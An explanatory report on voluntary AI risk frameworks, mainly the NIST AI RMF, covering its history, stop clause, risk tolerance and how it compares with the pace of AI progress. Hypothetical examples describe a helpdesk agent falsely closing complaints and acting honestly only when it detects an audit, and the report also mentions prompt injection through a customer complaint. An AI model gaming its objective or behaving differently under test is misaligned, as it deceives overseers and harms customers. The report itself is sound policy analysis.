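# Flexible risk frameworks for increasingly powerful AI: can a standard written for today's systems keep pace?

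## What is a voluntary risk framework, and what makes one flexible?

A voluntary risk framework is a published set of practices for finding, measuring and reducing risks, and no law requires organisations to follow it. Both governments and companies have written such frameworks for artificial intelligence. The main example is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), released in January 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. It is intended for organisations of any size in any sector.

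Such frameworks are usually flexible, in the hope that their guidance will outlast the systems that existed when it was written. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) states that flexibility matters most "where impacts are not easily foreseeable and applications are evolving". Whether this works for AI, where the most capable systems change within months, depends on the kind of flexibility a framework has and the kind of risk its users face.

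### Risk and the risk management cycle

NIST defines risk as a composite of how likely an event is and how large its consequences would be, whether good or bad. The definition in the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, covers only harm. As given on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, it combines how probable a harm is with how severe it would be.

A framework's definition of risk also determines whose losses count. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) compares two international documents. ISO 31000, which offers general guidance for any organisation, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, so a lost contract counts as a risk just as an injury does. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which concerns safety, covers only the probability and severity of harm to people. A company could manage risk competently under ISO 31000 while its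 customers suffer harms that never threaten the company's objectives. The paper gives priority to the safety definition for frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available.

Risk management is a cycle of steps, though their names vary between documents. An organisation identifies what could go wrong, analyses it, decides which risks are acceptable, treats the rest and keeps monitoring. An online shop might follow these steps when it hands part of its helpdesk to an AI agent, a system that can act as well as answer questions. The agent reads order records, replies to customers and issues refunds.

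The shop's staff begin by listing possible events. The agent might quote the wrong refund terms, show one customer another customer's address, or obey instructions that a fraudster has hidden in a complaint. The list has to include unintended uses, like the fraudster's. Ziosi and colleagues describe frameworks for anticipating misuse as immature, particularly for frontier systems, because what such a system can do depends on the prompt, the tools connected to it and the software around it.

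Analysis then assigns each event a likelihood and a severity. Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent handles 100,000 conversations a month. Tests suggest that it misstates refund terms in one conversation in 200, at an average cost of $30, and reveals an address in one in 100,000, at a cost of $15,000. Each event then has an expected loss of $15,000 a month, the first from 500 errors and the second from one leak.

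The shop has to choose which risks to accept, because the arithmetic doesn't determine that. It may accept refund errors, which it can correct afterwards, but not leaks, because a leaked address can put somebody in physical danger. The amount of risk that an organisation or a society chooses to accept is its risk tolerance.

NIST lists four options for treating a risk: mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept it. The shop could mitigate the leaks by cutting off the agent's access to addresses, or avoid refund errors by leaving refunds to its staff. It could also transfer the cost by buying insurance. Insurance protects the shop but doesn't make the customer whose address leaked any safer, so Ziosi and colleagues don't count transfer or acceptance as mitigation. Any risk that remains after treatment is called residual risk.

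The last step is monitoring. Staff sample transcripts, count complaints and start the process again when something changes. With AI, the change is often in the model itself. If the shop's supplier swaps in a more capable model, last month's error rates come from a system that the shop no longer runs.

Very little of this would be compulsory. *Risk levels*, a guide to the AI Act from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists customer service chatbots and spam filters among the uses that pose no particular risk and face few or no rules. An agent with power over refunds can do more damage than a chatbot that only talks, but most of the shop's guidance would still come from documents it doesn't have to follow.

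### Laws, standards, government frameworks and company policies

A law such as the EU's AI Act binds everyone within its scope, and public authorities can punish a breach. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing, the EU published the Act in July 2024, amended it in 2026 and will apply it in full from August 2028. The Act places heavier obligations on riskier systems and prohibits the riskiest.

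A standard is a document, agreed by a recognised standards body, that sets out practices or requirements. In July 2026 the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC published EN 18286, the first standard in support of the AI Act. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), it specifies how an organisation that provides AI systems should define, implement and maintain a quality management system, which is its internal machinery for keeping its products up to requirements. (The international counterpart is ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO/IEC (2023) present as the world's first standard for an AI management system.)

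Lawmakers can give a standard legal weight, although it is not itself a law. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) records that a European Commission decision made EN 18286 a "harmonised" standard on 14 October 2026. Under the AI Act, authorities presume that a high-risk system that conforms to a harmonised standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

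The AI RMF is a voluntary government framework. In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, the US Congress directed NIST to produce it but did not require anyone to use it. NIST describes the framework as "outcome-focused and non-prescriptive", meaning that it lists outcomes worth achieving and organisations decide how to achieve them.

Companies also write policies for themselves. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls its Responsible Scaling Policy a "voluntary framework for addressing catastrophic risks from advanced AI systems". The first version dates from September 2023 and the current one, version 3.4, from July 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). A policy of this type, covering severe risks from a company's own frontier models, is called a frontier safety framework. Most such policies use capability thresholds, levels of capability that trigger stated safeguards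 or a halt. The company that has to follow the policy can also amend it.

### The four functions of the AI RMF

The NIST AI RMF has four functions, divided into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Under Govern, an organisation sets its policies, assigns responsibility for AI risk and trains its people. Under Map, it works out what a system is for, where it will operate and whom it could affect, in enough detail to decide whether to go ahead. Under Measure, it tests and tracks the risks identified under Map, using numbers where it can and qualitative methods elsewhere. Under Manage, it ranks those risks, puts resources into treating them, and prepares for incidents, recovery and shutdown.

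Map, Measure and Manage correspond roughly to identifying, analysing and treating risk, while Govern applies to all three. The user decides what risk is acceptable, as NIST states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". Under one subcategory of Map, the organisation determines and documents its own tolerance, and under one subcategory of Measure, it demonstrates that residual risk stays within that tolerance. Two shops could therefore buy the same agent, obtain the same test results and both follow the AI RMF faithfully, yet one could launch the agent and the other reject it.

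The framework is general, so NIST provides for supplements called profiles, which apply it to a specific technology, sector or use, such as hiring or fair housing. NIST does not prescribe a template for profiles.

### Three meanings of "flexible"

People may call a framework flexible because of its wording, the choices it leaves to its users, or how easily its authors can revise it. These properties often occur together, and people can easily praise or blame one for the effects of another.

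The wording of a requirement determines when its meaning is settled. A fixed requirement is defined in advance, for example by a named test with a pass mark. The shop might have to withhold its agent if a specified set of 10,000 trial conversations produced more than one leaked address. With an open-ended requirement, such as "use state-of-the-art testing" for leaks, people must judge what it means when they apply it. This wording covers attacks that nobody had thought of when the requirement was drafted, but it also gives the shop room to argue that whatever testing it did was good enough.

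The AI RMF is open-ended almost throughout, including in its strictest advice. NIST advises organisations to stop developing and deploying a system that presents "unacceptable negative risk levels" until they can sufficiently manage the risks. It gives examples of unacceptable risk levels, such as when catastrophic risks are present, but no measurement for determining when a system has reached them. NIST leaves the choice of metrics and exact thresholds to human judgement.

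Legal theorists call fixed requirements "rules" and open-ended ones "standards", but in this report "standard" always means a document from a standards body.

A separate kind of flexibility is the freedom to choose which parts of a framework to apply. NIST lets users of the AI RMF select categories and subcategories, and take up the functions in any order once a governance structure is in place. The framework's listed actions "do not constitute a checklist". This freedom helps a company with four employees and no risk department, but it also allows a large developer to skip the most demanding subcategories and still announce that it uses the AI RMF.

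NIST designed the AI RMF to be revised. It calls the framework a "living document", has a numbering system for major and minor versions, and expects to hold a formal review by 2028. But planning revisions is weaker evidence of flexibility than making them regularly, and NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page still offers version 1.0, with a notice that a revision is under way. Anthropic, which doesn't need consensus among outside parties, brought three versions of its policy into effect in the ten weeks between 29 April and 8 July 2026. The ability to revise a policy this quickly also lets a company loosen its commitments just as fast.

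A document can have one of these properties without the others. The AI Act, for example, has open-ended wording, but providers cannot opt out of it and only the EU's legislators can amend it. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* identifies two open-ended duties in the Act, to anticipate "reasonably foreseeable misuse" and to apply measures that reflect the state of the art.

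When a more capable system arrives, who has to adjust depends on which of the three properties the framework relies on. If the wording is open-ended, whoever interprets the text must decide how it applies to the new system. If the framework is easy to revise, its authors must update it. If users are free to choose how they apply it, those who notice the change can respond, but others can carry on as before.

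### Alignment, capability and reliability

Many AI risks resemble those of other software, such as wrong answers, leaked data and outages under heavy demand. A further risk is that an AI system may not be aligned. An aligned system reliably pursues what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. Capability is what a system can do, whether or not it is meant or inclined to do it.

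Suppose the developer of the shop's agent trained it to maximise the share of complaints it closes. The agent could learn to solve customers' problems, or it could learn to mark difficult complaints as resolved without solving them. Both versions may be equally capable of handling a difficult complaint properly, but they pursue different goals, and a test of skill alone would not tell them apart.

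Ordinary reliability is closer to alignment and easier to mistake for it. NIST takes its definition from an international technical specification, which defines reliability as an item's ability to perform as required, "without failure", for a stated period under stated conditions. A brake pad that passes its tests under road conditions will normally work on the road. Unlike a brake pad, an AI system can sometimes tell a test from real use. If the shop's agent handles complaints honestly whenever a conversation looks like an audit and closes them falsely otherwise, it will pass every audit that it recognises. Repeating the same audit will not expose its failures because, unlike those of a worn part, they are consistent.

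Frontier developers already assess these properties separately. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues separately that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe and pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is very unlikely. The limitations it lists include the possibility that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be under test, is more common than the company believes.

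Alignment and capability both affect risk, which combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. Poor alignment makes a system more likely to act against its users' intentions, and greater capability increases the harm it could do if it did. A misaligned helpdesk agent loses a shop some goodwill and some money in refunds. The same tendency in a system that writes software or runs other agents could do far more damage, and a more capable system may also be better at hiding it. An organisation that upgrades its model can therefore face a much larger risk even if the system's tendencies have not changed.

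## What did the NIST framework say about aligning more powerful systems?

NIST listed aligning increasingly powerful systems as a challenge in its first outline of the AI RMF, in December 2021. It left this out of the March 2022 draft and version 1.0, released in January 2023. Version 1.0 contains a clause on stopping development when catastrophic risks are present, but each organisation decides when that clause applies.

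### Where the sentence came from

NIST began work on the framework with a public request for information on 29 July 2021. It asked what makes AI risks hard to manage and which characteristics make an AI system trustworthy. Its initial list of these characteristics included accuracy, reliability, robustness, privacy, safety, security, explainability and the mitigation of harmful bias, but not alignment.

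The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, urged NIST in its *Response to the request for Information* to pay attention to aggregate risk and to alignment. Aggregate risk arises when an effect too rare to trouble most users harms a whole society because so many people use the system. The institute gave the example of social media recommendations that radicalise only 0.1% of users. Most people would notice nothing, but on a platform with 100 million users, 100,000 people would be radicalised.

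The institute argued that AI systems were becoming more general-purpose, and that powerful ones could be extremely unsafe or unpredictable if developers had not aligned them with the intended objectives. It wanted NIST to offer training on the pitfalls of such systems, write process standards for designing their incentives, and invest more in safety research. It also wanted organisations to monitor general-purpose systems after release for early signs of safety problems.

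The Future of Life Institute also proposed adding generality and loyalty to the list of characteristics. It proposed generality because a general system is more likely to act in ways its developers did not expect. Loyalty meant the degree to which a system serves its user's interests rather than those of the company that built it. The institute worried that NIST's plan for a "living document" could become a reason to postpone addressing uncertain risks. Academic researchers who answered the same request warned that guidance built around a system's intended use would miss the risks of systems with many possible uses.

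NIST published its *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* on 13 December 2021. In the overview, NIST wrote that AI risks present "unique challenges", such as effects that are long-term, improbable, systemic and severe. It added that people tackling catastrophic scenarios should consider aggregate risks and "the need to ensure the alignment of ever more powerful advanced AI systems".

The passage follows the Future of Life Institute's reply almost word for word, with a few cuts. The institute wrote of "catastrophic or even existential risks", and NIST kept only "catastrophic". The institute also wanted to "proactively ensure" the alignment of "advanced or general" systems, and NIST dropped "proactively" and "or general".

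NIST did not turn the sentence into a procedure, and alignment does not appear among the concept paper's proposed functions or in its table of example categories. The paper was more specific about stopping work on a system. Under its Map function, an organisation would gather enough information to decide that an AI solution was unwarranted, and "to stop development or to refrain from deployment".

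### What the commenters asked for

NIST invited comments on the concept paper until 25 January 2022. Several groups specifically supported the alignment sentence, but they wanted different things done with it.

One of these replies, *Response to NIST AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper*, came from a group of researchers at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). They urged NIST to keep the proposed framework and "not water it down". They recommended that NIST retain the wording on alignment in its first draft and develop further guidance from it. They wanted frameworks "flexible enough to ensure the alignment of increasingly powerful AI systems".

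The CSER reply also requested a profile on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products are built on. It raised the concern that risks nobody could yet measure would "fall through the cracks" of the Measure function. This concern applies particularly to alignment, since an organisation that manages only what it can measure may leave alignment out altogether.

In *Comments on NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework December 2021 Concept Paper*, Baeza-Yates, Chen and colleagues agreed with the alignment sentence but doubted that a voluntary framework would be enough. Most of the group came from the US policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society of computing professionals. They argued that market forces will often fail to make companies manage risks to other people, because doing so costs money and slows deployment.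 They compared AI with food and medicines, whose safety consumers cannot inspect themselves.

Baeza-Yates and colleagues therefore asked NIST to sort applications into tiers and write more prescriptive standards for the highest tiers, which would include applications that put human life at risk. If NIST could not require specific tasks, they suggested that it publish the conditions for each tier and ask organisations to disclose which ones they had and had not met.

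The Future of Life Institute (2022) thanked NIST for including its themes and asked for more detail, including "clear guidance" on when to halt development or hold back a system. It also suggested an explicit list of applications and development practices that no mitigation could make acceptable. Its candidates included AI-powered hacking tools and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system is used to improve itself.

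The initial draft of the framework, which NIST published on 17 March 2022, did not include the passage. Schuett and Anderljung (2022) noted the omission in *Comments on the Initial Draft of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit. They said the draft's most important gap was the lack of any discussion of catastrophic risks to society. They asked NIST to restore the original passage and place it in the section on the challenges of AI risk management.

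Schuett and Anderljung also proposed adding a fourth guiding principle to the three in the draft, "Alignment with Human Values and Intentions", because AI systems frequently find ways to maximise their reward that their designers did not intend. They thought it would be most practical to ask organisations to align systems with the intentions of users or operators, since aligning them with human values would be harder.

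OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, also wanted NIST to address alignment more directly by adopting the same guiding principle. In its *Comments on the March 17, 2022 Initial Draft*, the company warned that the risks from alignment failures could be substantial as systems became more powerful. It also reported early progress from training models on human feedback, and expected the principle to encourage more such research.

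### What survived in version 1.0

NIST revised the text again that summer. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, reported that comments on the next draft would close on 29 September and that NIST planned to release the finished framework in January 2023, which it did.

The alignment sentence does not appear in the explanatory first part, the four tables of the Core or the appendices of version 1.0. NIST uses the verb "align" repeatedly, but for other purposes, such as aligning the framework with international standards. It comes closest when it says that responsible practices can help "align the decisions" people make about an AI system with their aims and values. But a company can make careful decisions that match its values and still train a model that pursues something else.

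Version 1.0 keeps little of the rest of the passage. The concept paper had presented long-term, improbable, systemic and severe effects as a special difficulty. Version 1.0 lists these qualities alongside their opposites, as ways in which AI risks can vary: long- or short-term, high- or low-probability, systemic or localised, high- or low-impact. The phrase "catastrophic risks" appears once, in the clause on stopping.

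NIST gives no reason for the omission in either document. The framework had to win consensus and suit every sector, and NIST had promised in the concept paper to focus on "measurable criteria". In 2022 there was no agreed measure of alignment, which may explain why NIST dropped the subject. But NIST could have named alignment as an example under either of two subcategories of Measure in version 1.0. Under one, organisations document the risks and traits that they will not or cannot measure. Under the other, they consider ways to track risks for which metrics don't yet exist.

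A developer that cares about alignment can still use parts of the Core. One subcategory of Manage covers mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems whose performance is inconsistent with their intended use. Other subcategories cover monitoring in operation and the ability to fail safely. These help once somebody has noticed that a system is misbehaving. If the shop's helpdesk agent falsely closes complaints only when nobody is checking, the staff will see no reason to turn it off.

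### The seven traits of trustworthy AI

In place of guiding principles, NIST organised version 1.0 around seven characteristics of trustworthy AI systems:

- **Valid and reliable.** Objective evidence confirms that the system meets the requirements of its intended use, and it keeps performing as required. NIST treats this trait as the base for the others.
- **Safe.** Under defined conditions, the system does not endanger human life, health, property or the environment.
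- **Secure and resilient.** The system resists attacks and unauthorised access, and it can withstand unexpected events or recover from them.
- **Accountable and transparent.** People who deal with the system can get information about it and its outputs, and it is clear who answers for the results.
- **Explainable and interpretable.** People can learn how the system reached an output and what that output means in context.
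- **Privacy-enhanced.** The design protects people's anonymity, confidentiality and control over their information.
- **Fair, with harmful bias managed.** The organisation deals with bias from society and institutions, from data and algorithms, and from human thinking.

NIST warns that these traits can conflict. Protecting privacy may reduce accuracy when data are sparse, for instance, and a more accurate model may be harder to interpret. Organisations have to balance the traits for each use.

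Alignment is not among NIST's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, and neither are generality and loyalty, which the Future of Life Institute had proposed. Validity comes closest, because a system that pursues the wrong goal does not meet the requirements of its intended use. But NIST defines validation in terms of evidence, and a model that recognises a test can produce favourable evidence by behaving well only during the test. Under safety, NIST recommends being able to shut down or modify systems that "deviate from intended or expected functionality", but this also depends on someone detecting the deviation.

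The list suits the problems most organisations had in 2023, such as a biased hiring tool or an opaque credit model. A company could also use it to examine a much more powerful system, but nothing in it would prompt the company to ask whether greater capability had made a hidden flaw more dangerous.

### Can the stop clause work?

NIST's strongest statement in version 1.0 is that development and deployment "should cease" while a system's risks are unacceptable, such as when significant negative impacts are imminent, severe harms are already occurring, or catastrophic risks are present.

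The clause is firmer than the March 2022 draft. As Schuett and Anderljung quoted it, that draft encouraged organisations to consider whether a system with unacceptable risks should be designed, developed or deployed "at all". They asked NIST to keep that wording because they feared that companies would release unsafe systems after spending heavily on them.

However, NIST placed the clause in the explanatory part of version 1.0, not among the 72 subcategories of the Core. A team that works only from the Core tables will find a more neutral step under Manage, which is to determine whether development or deployment "should proceed".

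Read literally, the clause makes risk unacceptable whenever catastrophic risks are present, regardless of anyone's risk tolerance. But it is hard to say when a catastrophic risk counts as "present". People can observe a severe harm that is already occurring, but a catastrophic risk is a probability, and few frontier developers could honestly put theirs at zero.

Somebody presumably has to choose the probability above which the clause applies, because it would halt frontier development everywhere if any probability above zero counted. NIST can hardly have meant that, since it lists "pro-innovation" among the framework's attributes. Where no law or sector guideline sets the threshold, NIST tells organisations to define a "reasonable risk tolerance" themselves.

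Two frontier developers could then reach opposite decisions, like the two shops that tested the same agent. Suppose, with invented figures, that both estimate a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a disaster that kills thousands of people. If the first has documented a tolerance of 1 in 1,000 and the second 1 in 100,000, the first carries on and the second stops. If the second company regrets stopping, it can raise its tolerance, and NIST expects tolerances to change "as AI systems, policies, and norms evolve".

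Separate tolerances also fail to limit the total risk. If ten companies each run a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster per year, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 1% a year and 9.5% over a decade, even though no company has exceeded its own limit. In the concept paper, NIST had wanted people to consider this kind of aggregate risk.

Another problem is who bears the risk. NIST defines risk tolerance as an organisation's "readiness to bear the risk in order to achieve its objectives". This works well enough for the shop's refund errors, because the shop pays for them. But most victims of a catastrophe would be people outside the company who had no part in setting its tolerance and might have gained little from its product.

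The Future of Life Institute tried to narrow this gap before NIST finished the framework. In its comments on the March 2022 draft, it recommended that companies exceeding their own tolerance should normally improve the system until it is back within the limit. It also asked NIST to state that companies should not offset harms with benefits. Otherwise a large enough expected profit could outweigh almost any danger.

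Version 1.0 of the framework only partly separates benefits from costs. NIST has organisations examine and document benefits and costs under separate subcategories, but it advises basing the decision to deploy on an assessment of risks, impacts, costs and benefits together, and it does not rule out netting benefits against costs.

NIST had a good reason not to prescribe a single risk tolerance, since no one figure could suit everything the framework covers, from spam filters to medical devices. Where a sector already has risk criteria, NIST tells organisations to follow them, so the stop clause can use a limit set outside the company. But the case for each company having its own limit is weaker for catastrophic risks to society, because the same public is exposed whichever company causes the disaster.

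NIST acknowledges part of the difficulty, warning that a risk management framework may be "not yet readily applicable" where questions about setting tolerances remain unresolved. Those questions are unresolved for catastrophic risk from frontier models, so the stop clause is hardest to apply to the risk for which it matters most.

The framework also doesn't require anyone outside the company to make the judgement. Under Govern, executive leadership takes responsibility for decisions about risk. Under Measure, regular assessments involve independent assessors or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, so a company can rely on its own staff. The clause can help managers who already want to stop, because they can cite a respected government document, but it sets no fixed limit for managers who want to continue.

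NIST has long planned to work on this gap. Its roadmap for the framework still lists guidance on "reasonable risk tolerances" as something it will develop with the community, along with ways to measure whether the framework is effective. The guidance would cover methods for developing risk tolerances, but organisations would still choose their own.

### Has NIST revised the framework?

NIST promised that the framework would be a living document, with a formal review by 2028. Schuett and Anderljung wanted a firmer commitment, such as updates "every two years and as appropriate", because they thought the framework's success would depend heavily on how often NIST revised it. On that schedule, a revision would have been due by January 2025. Nearly four years after the release, NIST has not issued even a minor update.

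Most of the new material has come as supplements. On 26 July 2024, NIST released a profile for generative AI, systems that produce text, images and other content. The profile is meant to help organisations identify the risks particular to generative AI, and it proposes actions that suit their own "goals and priorities". It partly meets the Cambridge researchers' request for a profile on foundation models. NIST also encourages outsiders to write profiles, and researchers at UC Berkeley have produced one for general-purpose AI.

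According to NIST, the White House used its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 to direct the agency to revise the framework and remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST mentions no additions, on alignment or anything else, in its summary of that instruction.

The removals would barely affect how version 1.0 deals with powerful systems. The text does not mention misinformation or climate change by name, although one subcategory covers the environmental impact of training and managing models. It has a category under Govern on workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility, and it recommends diverse teams in several places. Deleting these passages would reduce the advice on who should take part in risk decisions but would not change the stop clause or the rules on risk tolerance.

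The framework's main page and NIST's resource centre both carry notices that a revision is in progress, but neither offers a draft for comment, a publication date or a list of planned changes. It is therefore unknown whether alignment will return to the text, or whether the revision will go beyond the removals.

On 7 April 2026, NIST published a concept note for an AI RMF profile on critical infrastructure. The profile will guide operators towards risk management practices to consider when they use AI. It could address some catastrophic risks, since failures in critical infrastructure can harm many people at once, but it is for infrastructure operators, not developers of frontier models.

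NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announced a proposed framework for the test, evaluation, verification and validation of AI systems, which the AI RMF calls for. Comments closed on 6 October. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) reported that NIST has also begun to write "zero drafts" that it will pass to standards bodies, starting with one on documentation.

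NIST has given security more attention. Before a January 2026 workshop, it released a preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile, which applies its separate Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It was also preparing sets of security controls for AI systems.

The most recent draft (NIST, 2026), released on 9 November with comments open until 18 December, classifies attacks on AI agents and the available countermeasures. It uses the term "Super Intelligence (SI)" for the technology. The draft is relevant to the shop's agent if a fraudster takes control of the agent by hiding instructions in a complaint. If the agent falsely closes complaints because its training rewarded closing them, there is no attacker, and the shop needs different guidance.

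## How fast do AI systems change, and how fast do standards?

NIST released the AI RMF in January 2023 and has not revised it since, while AI developers have replaced their best models several times. Legal scholars call it the pacing problem when technology changes faster than the institutions that govern it can respond. The term comes from the subtitle of *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, a 2011 book edited by Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert.

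ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations agency for digital technologies, describes three lags in AI: governance moves more slowly than capability, safety research also moves more slowly than capability, and standards take too long to develop. Faster drafting would shorten only the last of these. It would not, for example, let a committee write down a reliable test for alignment before researchers have invented one.

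### How METR measures the pace of AI

The best-known measure of how fast AI is improving is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks.

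METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For the rest it relies on estimates. The model then makes six attempts at each task, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as:

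p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. If β were 1, the model would have an 80% chance of success on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon.

The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long a model can work alone, and models usually finish far sooner. An employer also can't safely hand a model every task below its horizon. METR gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

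Any single time horizon estimate is imprecise. METR (2026) estimated a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20. The growth rate is more certain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to include uncertainty about how long tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

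*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced METR's measure, found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. The current rate is nearly twice as fast.

### Capability on which tasks, and at what risk?

A time horizon measures capability, but risk also depends on what a system is inclined to do, what it has access to and who could get hurt. The shop from the earlier examples could raise its risk by giving its helpdesk agent access to customers' addresses, even if it kept the same model. METR prioritizes measurements that feed into assessments of risk from autonomous AI, but the time horizon is only one input to such an assessment.

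Horizons also vary widely with the kind of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning tasks, though they were growing at similar rates. Tesla's self-driving system improved more slowly, with its horizon doubling about every 20 months. At that rate, the horizon would grow less than fourfold during a three-year standards project, so a standard for self-driving cars would be easier to keep current than one for coding agents.

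Progress is clearest where software can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that it may not extend to work that is harder to verify. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes an exercise in which models designed new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, although the newest models came closer than models from a year earlier.

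In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found a similar gap for work inside companies by comparing horizons estimated from benchmark scores with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied.

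For a standard on everyday office use, METR's doubling time probably overstates the pace of change. It may be a better guide for a standard on cyberattacks, because an attacker can often tell immediately whether an attack has worked, much as METR's software can score a task automatically.

### From proposal to publication

Standards bodies work in stages that are broadly alike, according to AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance*, and a revision has to pass through the same acceptance process as a new standard. At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which writes many AI standards jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a project usually goes through six stages:

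1. **Proposal.** National standards bodies on the relevant committee vote for three months. ISO requires a simple majority, and at least five members must actively support the project and nominate experts.
2. **Preparation.** A working group writes a draft. Under the current directives from ISO/IEC (2026), its leader has to arrange a first meeting within 12 weeks.
3. **Committee.** Members of the committee comment, and the working group deals with their comments.
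4. **Enquiry.** National bodies consult their own experts and vote on a draft international standard.
5. **Approval.** Members may vote again on a final draft. An older planning guide from ISO sets the bar for both votes at two-thirds of participating members in favour, with no more than a quarter of all votes against.
6. **Publication.** ISO prepares the final text and releases it.

A standard often takes 18 to 36 months to go from proposal to publication, according to ITU, which cites an Oxford study of standards bodies. In its planning guide, ISO offers committees similar schedules of 18, 24 or 36 months, but these begin only once members have approved the proposal. The three-month vote and any preliminary work add to that time.

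Under rules in force since 5 October 2026, committees may spend up to 24 months on that preliminary work, as ISO27001security's *Updated ISO/IEC Directives* explains. They then have 36 months to complete a full international standard, or 48 with an extension. A project could therefore take more than five years without missing a deadline, or more than six with the extension.

At least one AI standard has taken nearly that long. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, said that the ISO/IEC standard on AI risk management took four to five years. ITU reports that he considered this far too long. NIST, which doesn't have to organise international votes, went from its first request for information to version 1.0 of the AI RMF in 18 months.

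### How much can change while a committee works?

If horizons double every d months, they grow by a factor of 2^(T/d) over a project of T months. The table compares METR's current doubling time with the older one of seven months.

| Length of project | Doublings at 3.6 months | Growth in time horizon | Growth at the older rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 5 | 32 times | 6 times |
| 24 months | 6.7 | about 100 times | 11 times |
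| 36 months | 10 | about 1,000 times | 35 times |
| 60 months | 16.7 | about 100,000 times | 380 times |

Starting from 27 hours, five doublings would give a horizon of 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work. Ten would give nearly 14 years. But a METR researcher wrote in January 2026 that speculating about horizons of months or years is "fraught", because METR's tasks are self-contained while most projects of that length require people to work together.

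A horizon 32 times as long also doesn't mean a model is 32 times as capable. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing scale can show how many times better one model is than another, because a one-point gain does not always represent the same improvement. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that models extend their horizons from 3 minutes to 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The table is best read as a rough count of how many generations of models a committee will see before it publishes a standard.

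It also assumes that the doubling time stays constant, and small errors in that figure compound. If the doubling time were 10% shorter than 3.6 months, growth over 36 months would be about 2,200-fold instead of 1,000-fold, and if it were 10% longer, growth would be about 550-fold.

Google DeepMind's experience supports the assumption of a constant rate. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported in October that the company's internal capability index had risen steadily. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but the company had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. The index does not measure time horizons, so it can't confirm the 3.6-month figure.

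METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's central estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the gain but had no decisive evidence. Outsiders cannot easily check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

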